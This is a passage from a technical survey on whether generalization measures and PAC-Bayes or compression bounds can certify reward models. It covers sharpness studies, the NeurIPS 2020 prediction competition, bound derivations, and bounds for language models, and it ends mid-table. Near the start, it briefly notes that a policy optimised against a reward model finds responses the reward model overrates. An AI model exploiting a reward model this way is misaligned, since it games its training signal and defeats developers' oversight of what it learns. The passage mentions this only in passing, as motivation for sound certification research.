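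For certification, a measure's worst-case accuracy is a better guide than its average accuracy, because a developer wants to know about one particular reward model, trained with one particular recipe. A good average over thousands of recipes is reassuring only if the developer's recipe resembles a random draw from those studied, and there is usually no reason to think it does. Retraining with new seeds won't reveal that the measure fails for this recipe if it is wrong on every seed. Trying many recipes and keeping the model with the lowest value makes the problem worse, because it effectively searches for recipes where the measure is misleadingly low, much as a policy finds responses that a reward model overrates.

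The worst case is a severe standard when a single bad change out of thousands determines the score. Dziugaite and colleagues don't demand success under every conceivable change, and they report that on SVHN alone some measures were quite robust across 90% of the changes tested. A misranking also doesn't refute a theorem, because a bound can hold for two networks and still be higher for the better one. But it does show that the bound is loose for at least one of them, by at least as much as it gets the difference between them wrong.

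### The prediction competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes an open competition at that year's NeurIPS conference. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training set and returned a number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap. They could download two sets of networks to develop their programs and see their scores on two more. Four further sets, which they never saw, decided the result. There were 550 networks in all, trained on six image datasets.

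The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information. This is how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure helps to predict which has the larger gap, when some of their hyperparameters are already known. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is taken for the choice of known hyperparameters that makes it lowest. The test is demanding, and on a similar score in the 2019 study, magnitude-aware sharpness reached only 0.054, compared with 0.164 for the true gap with two points of noise.

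The score also ignores whether a measure rises or falls as the gap grows. In 2019 the spectral bound scored 0.036, higher than the path norm's 0.024, even though the spectral bound ranked networks backwards. A high score therefore shows that a measure carries information about the gap, but the direction of the relationship still has to be checked.

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, describes the leading entries. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, measured how tightly the network's internal representations of each class clustered, and combined this with the network's accuracy on images made by blending two training images of the same class. The runners-up measured how well accuracy held up when they flipped, cropped or recoloured the training images.

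Neither approach transferred well to new networks. Mouton reports that the winning entry's score was 41% lower on the unseen networks than on the development networks, and the runner-up's was 76% lower. Entries based on altered images were especially prone to such drops, because an alteration that is harmless in one dataset can matter in another. Some of the networks had also been trained on altered images, so their robustness to such changes was a poor predictor of how well they would do.

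Several later papers report better scores. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained an image generator on each training set and used it to produce a labeled synthetic test set. It then measured the difference between each network's accuracy on the training images and on the synthetic ones. This measure beat those of the top three teams by a large margin on tasks involving CIFAR-10 or one common type of network. According to Mouton, the method gave no usable results on the two smallest datasets, which had too few images to train a good generator. Mouton also notes that the later papers don't report results for development and test networks separately, so some of the improvement may come from tuning to networks that were by then public.

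Using a synthetic test set is close to abandoning measures and testing the network instead. This would be easy to do for a reward model, since language models can write any number of new response pairs. But another model would also have to label the pairs, so the result would show how far the reward model agrees with that model, which may share the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer.

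### Sharpness in fine-tuned transformers

Sharpness was the most promising measure in the 2019 study. The intuition is that if a small change in the weights hardly affects the training loss, a small change in the data may hardly affect it either. But the study used small convolutional networks trained from scratch, which differ greatly from reward models built on pretrained transformers. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested sharpness in a setting much closer to such reward models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*.

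They first had to deal with an ambiguity. In many networks one can double the weights of one layer and halve those of the next without changing any output, but the loss then reacts differently to a disturbance of fixed size. Plain sharpness can therefore take very different values for what is really the same function. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by letting each weight change only in proportion to its own size:

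$$S_\rho(w) \;=\; \max_{|\delta_i| \,\le\, \rho |w_i|} L(w+\delta) \;-\; L(w)$$

Here *L* is the loss on a small batch of training examples, *w* the weights and δ the disturbance, and the result is averaged over batches. In most of the tests ρ was 0.002 or less, so no weight moved by more than 0.2%. Another problem is that multiplying a classifier's outputs by a constant changes its loss but none of its decisions. The researchers therefore also computed a version with normalised outputs. (Reward models have the same freedom, since doubling every score leaves all rankings as they were.)

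Sharpness did not correlate with test error across the models in any of three collections of transformers, and the flattest models did not reliably have low test error either. Each comparison was between models with the same architecture and training set, which should have made either pattern easier to find.

1. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mostly separated models trained with dropout or a related technique from those trained without.
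2. The second collection contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best ones on ordinary test images. On sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, flatter models did consistently worse.
3. The third was 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one type of trick question their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

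The learning rate explains much of the CLIP result. Higher learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions, and they often improve generalization when a network starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, however, a high learning rate overwrites features from pretraining that would have helped on unfamiliar images. Sharpness followed the learning rate in both cases, whether or not a higher rate improved generalization.

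The researchers went back to CIFAR-10 to check whether transformers or large datasets were the cause. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 small transformers to within 1% of perfect training accuracy. Sharpness predicted test error within groups of convolutional networks that used the same data augmentation. When the researchers pooled these groups, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for the other. For the transformers, the correlation was weak even within groups.

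A toy model suggests that no single definition of sharpness could work everywhere. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, β_i = u_i v_i. With suitable scaling, the average effect of a small random disturbance depends on the sum of the |β_i|, and the worst-case effect depends on the largest |β_i|. A small sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, but a small maximum is better when all of them matter a little. The right definition therefore depends on the true relationship in the data, which the learner is still trying to find.

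Newer work has not settled whether sharpness predicts generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another definition of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes one that stays the same under any smooth change of parameters that preserves the function. This measure predicted generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across batch sizes and optimizers, although on CIFAR-10 the relationship was not consistent across learning rates. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that regularization often leads to sharper solutions, which can generalize better and be better calibrated. The two positive results would be more persuasive if they held for the fine-tuned models on which adaptive sharpness failed.

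The evidence for large language models is thin. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed whether sharpness predicts generalization under LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses a simple measure of sharpness, the average rise in loss after adding random noise to the weights, as one of several signals to predict a fine-tuning run's outcome from a short trial. Flatter trial runs tended to be associated with higher accuracy. But the noise has the same size for every weight, so this measure is open to the rescaling problem that adaptive sharpness was designed to remove.

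Other measures use a network's internal representations. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective number of dimensions a model's final representations occupy correlates with performance at 0.75 across language and vision models, after adjusting for model size. The calculation needs no labels. But the study compares whole models of different kinds, and a developer choosing between reward models fine-tuned from the same base faces much finer distinctions.

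### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Ranking tests check only which of two values is larger, so they can miss large swings in the values themselves. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for such swings by changing one training setting at a time in ways that barely affected test error. A good measure should also barely change in these cases.

The path norm varied greatly with the optimizer and learning rate. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on small amounts of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), it was around 100,000 with SGD with momentum, a common optimizer. Switching to Adam, another optimizer, at the same learning rate reduced it to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 100,000 again. As the training set grew, the path norm fell steadily with SGD but went both down and up with Adam. A tenfold change in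 learning rate also reversed how it responded to wrong labels in the training data.

With Adam at the higher learning rate, ResNet-50's path norm kept climbing after the network reached 100% training accuracy, which took about 114 passes through the data. A likely reason is that the optimizer keeps increasing the scale of the outputs, which lowers the loss without changing any classification.

Zhang and Louis also constructed a case in which only the scale of the weights changes. In networks with normalization layers, the overall size of many weights has no effect on the output. They prove that such a network computes the same function at every step whether it is trained with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay or with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule. The weights in the second run can become far larger, which increases any measure that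 depends on their raw size, even though the two networks make identical predictions.

The original PAC-Bayes measure from the 2019 study was more stable, but it did not reflect how difficult the datasets were. It changed with the amount of training data, yet its values were nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' error rates on these datasets differ widely and fall at different speeds as training data increase. Stability alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a measure. The most stable measures by Zhang and Louis's own instability score were those that count parameters, which cannot change with the optimizer because they do not depend on the trained weights.

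One bound did track difficulty. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights would label the whole training set correctly, and it rises as that probability falls. Random networks are far more likely to produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so the bound is higher when the labels are noisy or the task is hard. In tests on two-class versions of the three datasets, it put them in the right order, followed their learning curves, rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels, and stayed below the error rate of random guessing. The choice of optimizer does not affect the bound, because it depends on the function that fits the data and not on the trained weights.

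One objection to Zhang and Louis is that optimizers affect generalization, so a measure should respond to them. They agree that it should when the optimizer changes the network's predictions, but they object to measures that change sharply while predictions and test error stay the same. Another objection is that correcting these measures for scale or for distance from the starting weights already solves the problem. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested such corrected versions and still found reversals.

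The third objection, and the most serious for reward models, concerns their preferred bound. The calculation replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of infinitely wide networks. This leaves out feature learning, in which real networks develop new internal representations during training. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, it also covers randomly drawn classifiers, not the deployed network. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and present the bound as a reference point for judging other measures. For a reward model, the chance that random weights would reproduce thousands of human preferences about text must also be minuscule, and it has little to do with how easily a pretrained model learns them.

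Fragility is less of a problem for a certificate than for an explanation, because an upper bound that jumps from 0.1 to 100,000 can be true both times if it includes all its constants. But a developer who needs a small value would have to hope that the chosen optimizer produces one, and the audit gives no reason to think that runs with small values generalize better.

### No ranking study of reward models

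No published study appears to have taken many trained reward models and tested whether a range of measures computed from their weights and training data predict their accuracy on new preference pairs. Researchers normally use labels to study how reward models generalize. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines generalization as accuracy on unseen preference pairs, as several earlier papers do. *RMGAP* (2026) uses labelled comparisons to evaluate 24 model configurations with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. One of its scores, the consistency of a model's rankings when someone rephrases the prompt, resembles the runner-up's method in the 2020 competition. The benchmark treats this score as separate from accuracy because a model can be right about the best response and still rank the others erratically.

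Two recent papers come somewhat closer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on different preference datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. It also computed the models' margins and a measure of connectivity, which reflects how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. Models trained on two of the datasets had fairly large margins but low connectivity, and did worse than a model with higher connectivity, so margins alone could not explain accuracy. But connectivity is calculated using the test distribution, the study compares datasets rather than training recipes, and the test labels came from another reward model.

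*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a reward model for images. It defines sharpness as how abruptly the score changes near an image, with the reward model's weights held fixed. As an image generator trained against the reward model, higher sharpness correlated with lower image quality (−0.80 and −0.67, measured using two other reward models in place of human judges). Sharpness could therefore help show where a reward model is unreliable, which matters a great deal once a policy is optimised against it. But it does not rank reward models, and two quantities that both drift during training can correlate strongly without any direct link.

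A proper study would need some changes to the method. The image networks had nearly perfect training accuracy, so a small gap meant a low test error. With noisy preferences, a model can have a small gap and still have a high test error. A reward model with 30% training error and 31% test error has a much smaller gap than one with 10% and 27%, but the second is the better model. Differences between similar models would also be hard to detect. On 10,000 independent test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so many comparisons would have to be discarded, as the 4,000 changes in width were.

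The 50 copies of BERT are probably the best available indication of what such a study would find. Like reward models, they were transformers fine-tuned on pairs of texts. On familiar data, the copies differed so little that a measure had almost nothing to predict. They differed by up to 50 points on unfamiliar data, but sharpness did not predict which ones would fail.

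## How does a PAC-Bayes bound produce a nontrivial number?

PAC-Bayes bounds put an upper limit on a network's error rate, rather than only ranking networks. Since 2017, researchers have used them to guarantee error rates well below that of random guessing for networks with far more weights than training examples.

The finite-class bound adds the same ln *K* for every network, however plausible. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the price is lower for networks that seemed likely in advance. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution over networks, the prior *P*. After training, one chooses a second distribution, the posterior *Q*, which may depend on the data in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* independent training examples, every posterior satisfies

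$$R(Q) \;\le\; \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the risk and the training error, each averaged over networks drawn from *Q*. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks *h* drawn from *Q*. For example, if *Q* is *P* restricted to a region that holds a thousandth of *P*'s probability, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The larger the share of the prior's networks that fit the data, the smaller the penalty can be.

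*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) traces this form to McAllester (1999), with a later refinement by Maurer. The names "prior" and "posterior" are a little misleading because, as *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) points out, no likelihood connects the two distributions, unlike in Bayesian statistics. A badly chosen prior makes the penalty large, but the bound still holds.

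### The derivation

The proof works with the prior, which knows nothing about the data, and then pays to move to the posterior.

1. **Change of measure.** Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each network. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big]$$

Weighting each network by P(h)/Q(h) turns the average of e^φ under *P* into the average of e^{φ − ln(Q/P)} under *Q*. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms gives the result.

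2. **Concentration.** Choose φ(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), where

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

is the KL divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities *q* and *p*. It is zero when training error equals risk and grows as they move apart. For a network chosen before the data, the number of training errors *k* follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of e^φ over training sets is

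$$\sum_{k=0}^n \binom nk R^k(1-R)^{n-k}\cdot\frac{(k/n)^k(1-k/n)^{n-k}}{R^k(1-R)^{n-k}} \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^n \binom nk \Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}$$

The unknown risk *R* cancels. Each of the *n* + 1 remaining terms is the chance of exactly *k* heads in *n* tosses of a coin with bias *k/n*, so it is at most 1, and the sum is at most *n* + 1. Maurer's refinement lowers that bound to 2√*n*.

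3. **Markov's inequality.** The limit holds for each network separately, and *P* does not depend on the data, so it also holds for the average over *P*. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^φ under *P* is therefore at most 2√n/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The posterior plays no part in this step, which is why one can choose it afterwards.

4. **Combination.** Put this limit into step 1 and divide by *n*. Because kl is convex, Jensen's inequality also lets us replace the average of kl by the kl of the averages:

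$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns this into the square-root bound. Instead, solving numerically for the largest R(Q) that satisfies the last line gives the kl form, which is tighter, especially when errors are rare.

### What 5,000 nats cost

With 55,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and 95% confidence, the logarithm adds only 9.1 nats, and the penalty is the square root of 5,009.1/110,000, or about 0.21. A posterior with 3% training error then has a risk of at most about 24%, or about 16% by the kl form. If the divergence were zero, the penalty would be less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the posterior's divergence from the prior.

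The kl form also shows how far the posterior can move from the prior before the bound becomes vacuous. With no training errors, the bound is R ≤ 1 − e^{−c}, where *c* is the right-hand side of the last display. On a yes-or-no task, this reaches 50% when *c* is ln 2, which is one bit per example. A yes-or-no label also takes one bit, so the bound is vacuous unless specifying the posterior, given the prior, takes fewer bits than writing out the labels.

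A network with millions of weights can stay within this budget because the divergence doesn't count weights. If *P* and *Q* are Gaussian distributions with the same variance λ for every weight, centred at w₀ and *w*, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\lambda}$$

A weight that barely moves adds almost nothing to the bound. A large λ reduces how much any movement adds, but it also makes the weights noisier, and the networks drawn from *Q* must still classify well. Flat solutions tolerate this noise, so they help here, even though sharpness proved an unreliable guide to which network generalizes best.

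### The first result for modern networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, turned this into a numerical method. They first trained an ordinary network to classify 55,000 MNIST digits as 0–4 or 5–9. They then started from its weights and adjusted the centre of a Gaussian posterior and the variance of each weight over 200,000 steps to minimize the bound itself.

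They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which made the bounds much tighter. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged, so every network has a huge number of equivalent copies. A prior centred at zero gives these copies equal probability, while one centred at the starting weights gives higher probability to copies near where training began. Finally, they drew 150,000 networks from each posterior to estimate its training error and used the kl form of the bound.

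| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.47 million | 2.4 million | 0.47 million |
| Test error, original network | 1.8% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Training error, posterior average | 2.8% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Test error, posterior average | 3.4% | 3.5% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | vacuous |

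The PAC-Bayes bounds were nearly five to more than six times the posterior's test error, and a held-out bound on the same task was about 3%. The PAC-Bayes bounds were still well below 50%, even though the networks had between 6 and 43 times as many weights as training examples. With random labels, the penalty alone was 135 percentage points. The bound's value therefore depends on what the network learned, so the random-label test does not rule it out as it does bounds based only on the architecture. A Rademacher bound based on the path norm, which Dziugaite and Roy also computed, became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data.

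### Short descriptions

A compression bound is the special case in which the posterior puts all its probability on one network *h*, so the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). To make the prior favour networks with short descriptions, one chooses a code before seeing the data that gives each network a string of ℓ(h) bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^{−ℓ(h)} add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior probabilities P(h), and the divergence is ℓ(h) ln 2.

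For a single network the proof no longer needs a change of measure. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each network separately, with a failure probability of δ·2^{−ℓ(h)}. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every network satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Giving *K* networks equal prior probability recovers the finite-class bound. With 50,000 examples, a description of one kilobyte (8,192 bits) adds about 24 percentage points to the error bound. InstructGPT's reward model would take up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a nontrivial bound depends on finding a much shorter description of a network that still works.

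*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first such guarantees for networks and problems of practical size, but called them "far from tight". Its best bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% error for random guessing among a thousand categories. As an example of success, the paper describes a network with 10% training error and 30% test error, compressed to 30 kilobytes. The kl form would give this network a bound of about 32%.

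Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much shorter descriptions by training fewer numbers. They wrote the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A w$$

where θ₀ is the random starting point, *A* is a fixed random matrix, and *w* is a short vector. Anyone who knows the random seed can rebuild θ₀ and *A*, so the description needs to contain only *w*. They rounded each entry of *w* to one of a few levels, which they learned during training, and gave the commonest levels the shortest codes. With 2,000 entries and eight levels, the whole description takes at most 6,218 bits, or 0.76 kilobytes. A longer vector fits the training data better but costs more bits, and the researchers picked the length that gave the best bound. They paid for that choice too, by including it in the description.

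| Dataset | Error of guessing | Bound, random start | Bound, start from a network pretrained on other data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The compressed MNIST network took up about 0.4 kilobytes and the CIFAR-10 network 1.2. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% whatever the length of *w*. This was unavoidable, because a network that reproduces the labels is itself a description of them, and at most one random labelling in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more.

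On CIFAR-10, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The bound fell even though the pretrained network was much larger, because the change made by fine-tuning was easy to compress. This setup is the closest to a reward model, which also starts from a pretrained network.

Zhang and Louis object that these bounds reveal little about why the original networks generalize. For CIFAR-10 from a random start, the compressed size of 1.2 kilobytes adds about 26 percentage points to the error bound, so the compressed network must get roughly a third of its own training images wrong. The original network may get almost none wrong. Zhang and Louis also found that the divergence stayed nearly flat as the training set grew, and argue that it does not capture how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. A flat divergence helps a certificate, though,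 because the penalty then falls to about a third with ten times as much data. By contrast, the spectral-norm bounds in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments rose as the training set grew.

### Priors trained on part of the data

The smallest numbers in the last column come from using part of the training data to choose the prior. The prior must not depend on the examples used to evaluate the bound, but it can depend on others. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on half of the training set, centred the prior on its weights, and evaluated the bound on the other half. They could use both halves to train the posterior.

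On MNIST with all ten digits, a small convolutional network with a random prior had a certified error of 21.65% and a test error of 5.13%. With a trained prior, the certified error was 1.55% and the test error was 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the data had a certified error of 16.67% and a test error of 14.75%. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports tight certificates across six datasets and also finds that training the prior is crucial.

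Lotfi and colleagues argue that such a bound is effectively a held-out test. If the prior already classifies well, the posterior can equal the prior. The divergence is then zero, and the bound is essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to the second half of the data. The MNIST result supports their argument. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, and the posterior's divergence from the prior was only a few nats. If that network did equally well on the 30,000 images reserved for the bound, a held-out bound in kl form would have certified it at about 1.2%, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%.

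The argument for PAC-Bayes over a held-out test is that it uses every example for learning, while the test sets some aside. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning. They also used the certificate to choose training settings, and across more than 600 runs on a reduced MNIST training set, lower certificates went with lower test error. But the advantage was small in their results. The trade-off between test error and the certificate was clearest in a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network. When the posterior learned enough from the second half of the data to cut the prior's error from 25.2% to 23.1%, the certificate was 37.3%. A training objective that kept the posterior close to the prior gave a test error of 25.4% but a certificate of 29.0%. One can also use held-out data to choose among *K* candidates, with the same kind of ln *K* penalty in the bound.

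The bound therefore explains only the learning that takes place between the prior and the posterior. It is still a valid certificate, but a developer could usually get a similar number more simply. This objection applies less to bounds that start from a network pretrained on other data, because they cover everything the network learned from the labelled examples.

### Dependent examples and unbounded losses

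Step 2 of the derivation requires independent examples. Copying every example a hundred times would cut the computed penalty to a tenth of its value at the same divergence, even though the copies add no information. The usual remedy is to count each group of related examples, such as preference pairs that share a prompt, as one observation, which makes *n* smaller. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) counts each document as one observation because neighbouring words are not independent.

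Another option is to draw chunks at random from a fixed collection and bound the average over that collection. This makes the draws independent, but the guarantee doesn't cover text outside the collection.

The loss must also have a known maximum. Suppose a model incurs a loss of one million on one input in a million and zero otherwise. Its average loss is 1, but a sample of 55,000 inputs has about a 95% chance of showing no loss at all. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and avoid the problem. The logistic loss used to train reward models has no upper limit, so a bound on it needs some adjustment:

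- Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues never let the probability of the correct answer count as less than 1 in 100,000. This caps their logarithmic loss at 11.5, and in the original units the penalty is 11.5 times what it would be for an error rate.
- For language models, Lotfi and colleagues blend each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing. The guarantee then covers the blended model, and the penalty grows with the largest loss that remains possible.
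- One can assume instead that extreme losses are rare in a specified way, but someone then has to justify the assumption. Lotfi and colleagues found no obvious one for language models.

### Priors that have seen the data

If we could choose the prior after training, we could set it equal to the posterior. The divergence would then be zero, and even a network that had memorised its training set would receive an almost perfect certificate. Step 3 rules this out because its average over *P* assumes that *P* was chosen independently of the data.

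Some flexibility barely loosens the bound. Dziugaite and Roy didn't know how wide their prior should be, so they allowed a grid of widths and divided δ among them, which accounts for around a dozen of the more than 5,000 nats in their bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that allowing for even 42 million combinations of training settings would hardly have changed their certificates. Splitting the data has a larger downside, since only the second part counts towards *n*.

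A third approach trains the prior on all the data with a differentially private method, which limits how much any one example can influence the prior. A correction term then accounts for using the data twice. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the privacy guarantee held only in the limit of endless training, not for an actual run. The method's best MNIST bound was 21%, for a predictor with 12% test error. When the test error fell to 6%, the bound rose to 65%.

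### Certifying the network that people use

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks drawn from the posterior, so a single deployed network could do worse than that average, though in practice it often does better. In the MNIST run with a random prior, the network at the centre of the posterior had a test error of 2.57%, about half the posterior's average, but the bound doesn't apply to that network on its own.

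A majority vote among the posterior's networks does have a guarantee. On a two-way choice, at least half of the networks are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the networks' average error. A 16% bound on the average therefore gives a 32% bound on the vote, and each prediction requires running many networks. A compression bound covers one fixed network, the compressed one. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the compressed network's error can be used to bound the original's.

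*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 ImageNet networks as their developers released them. Its method, which isn't a PAC-Bayes bound, divides the input space into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. The regions must not depend on the training set or the network. The bound is the training error plus a penalty computed from these counts. For one large vision transformer with 3.5% training error and 20.3% test error, the bound was 40.1% with randomly placed regions and 30.0% with regions placed using the ImageNet validation images.

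The penalty doesn't depend on the network. With random regions, it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an Inception network on random ImageNet labels, and it reached 95.2% training accuracy. The formula would limit its error on new examples to about 41%, but no network can get below 99.9% error on random labels with a thousand categories. These data would satisfy the theorem's stated conditions, independent examples and a bounded loss, and the bound would fail on practically every draw of the data. The theorem therefore can't be true as stated for every network that depends on its training data.

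The error seems to lie in a step of the proof that treats the trained network as fixed and then averages over the networks that training might return. Once we know which network training returned, the training examples no longer behave like a fresh sample, because training fitted the network to them. Than and Phan also report that one component of their more general bound had a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. But they computed it from the labelled validation set, which reveals the test error directly. Without a further condition that excludes memorisation, the method does not certify a trained network.

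### The same distribution at test time

Like the held-out bound, a PAC-Bayes bound covers only the distribution that supplied its examples. It extends to another distribution if no input-label pair becomes more than *C* times as likely, because the error can then rise by a factor of at most *C*. Even a modest change would make Dziugaite and Roy's best bound, 16.1%, vacuous once *C* exceeded 3.1.

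## How far have nonvacuous bounds reached language models?

Reward models usually start out as language models, so bounds that worked only for image classifiers would be of limited use. Since 2023, researchers have obtained nonvacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights. Most of these bounds cover how well a model predicts existing text. A result from July 2026 covers the answers a model writes itself, which is closer to what a policy does.

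A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is usually minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that token. An average loss of *b* bits means that the correct token typically received a probability of one in 2^b. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Uniform guessing therefore gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and any bound above that is vacuous.

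### Whole documents

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first of these bounds by counting each document as one observation. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens. Their compression method, SubLoRA, extends the one for image networks:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

Here θ₀ is again the random starting point. The description only has to include the short trainable vector *w* and a few settings. The fixed random matrix *P* expands *w* into the entries of LoRA's small matrices, and multiplying these in pairs gives the changes to the full weights.

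The compressed model's best bound was 12.12 bits per token, fairly close to its loss of 10.53 on validation text, but the model was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, far worse than guessing. The ordinary model typically gave the right token about one chance in 20. The compressed model typically gave it one in 1,500, and its bound guaranteed one in 4,500. Larger versions of the compressed model, with up to 849 million weights, had slightly better bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits.

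Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text after shuffling the tokens in each sequence. The bound in bits stayed nonvacuous, so a model can do better than guessing on this measure by learning little more than which words tend to occur together.

### Single tokens

A text dataset has far more tokens than documents, so counting each token as an observation would greatly reduce the penalty, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles this dependence with martingales.

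Take the expected loss on the next token, given all the text before it, and subtract the actual loss. Whatever the earlier text was, this difference averages zero. The running total of such differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where each bet may depend on earlier results. Hoeffding's proof needs independence only to split the expectation of an exponential into separate factors. With a martingale, one can instead average over the last token while holding the earlier text fixed, bound that factor, and then do the same for the token before it. The result is Azuma's inequality. Applied to every model *h* with prior probability P(h), it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

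$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(X_i)\mid x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_h(x_i) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where ℓ_h is the loss, *m* is the number of tokens and Δ̂ is a kind of average of the loss's largest possible range at each token.

With so many observations, extreme compression became unnecessary. It was enough to take models that others had already trained and store each weight in fewer bits. The table includes Meta's LLaMA2 models, whose bounds use a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

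| Model | Compression | Bound, bits per token | Bound on top-1 error | Guessing, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Structured matrices during training | 7.65 | 75.9% | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Rounding after training | 7.61 | 74.8% | 15.62 |
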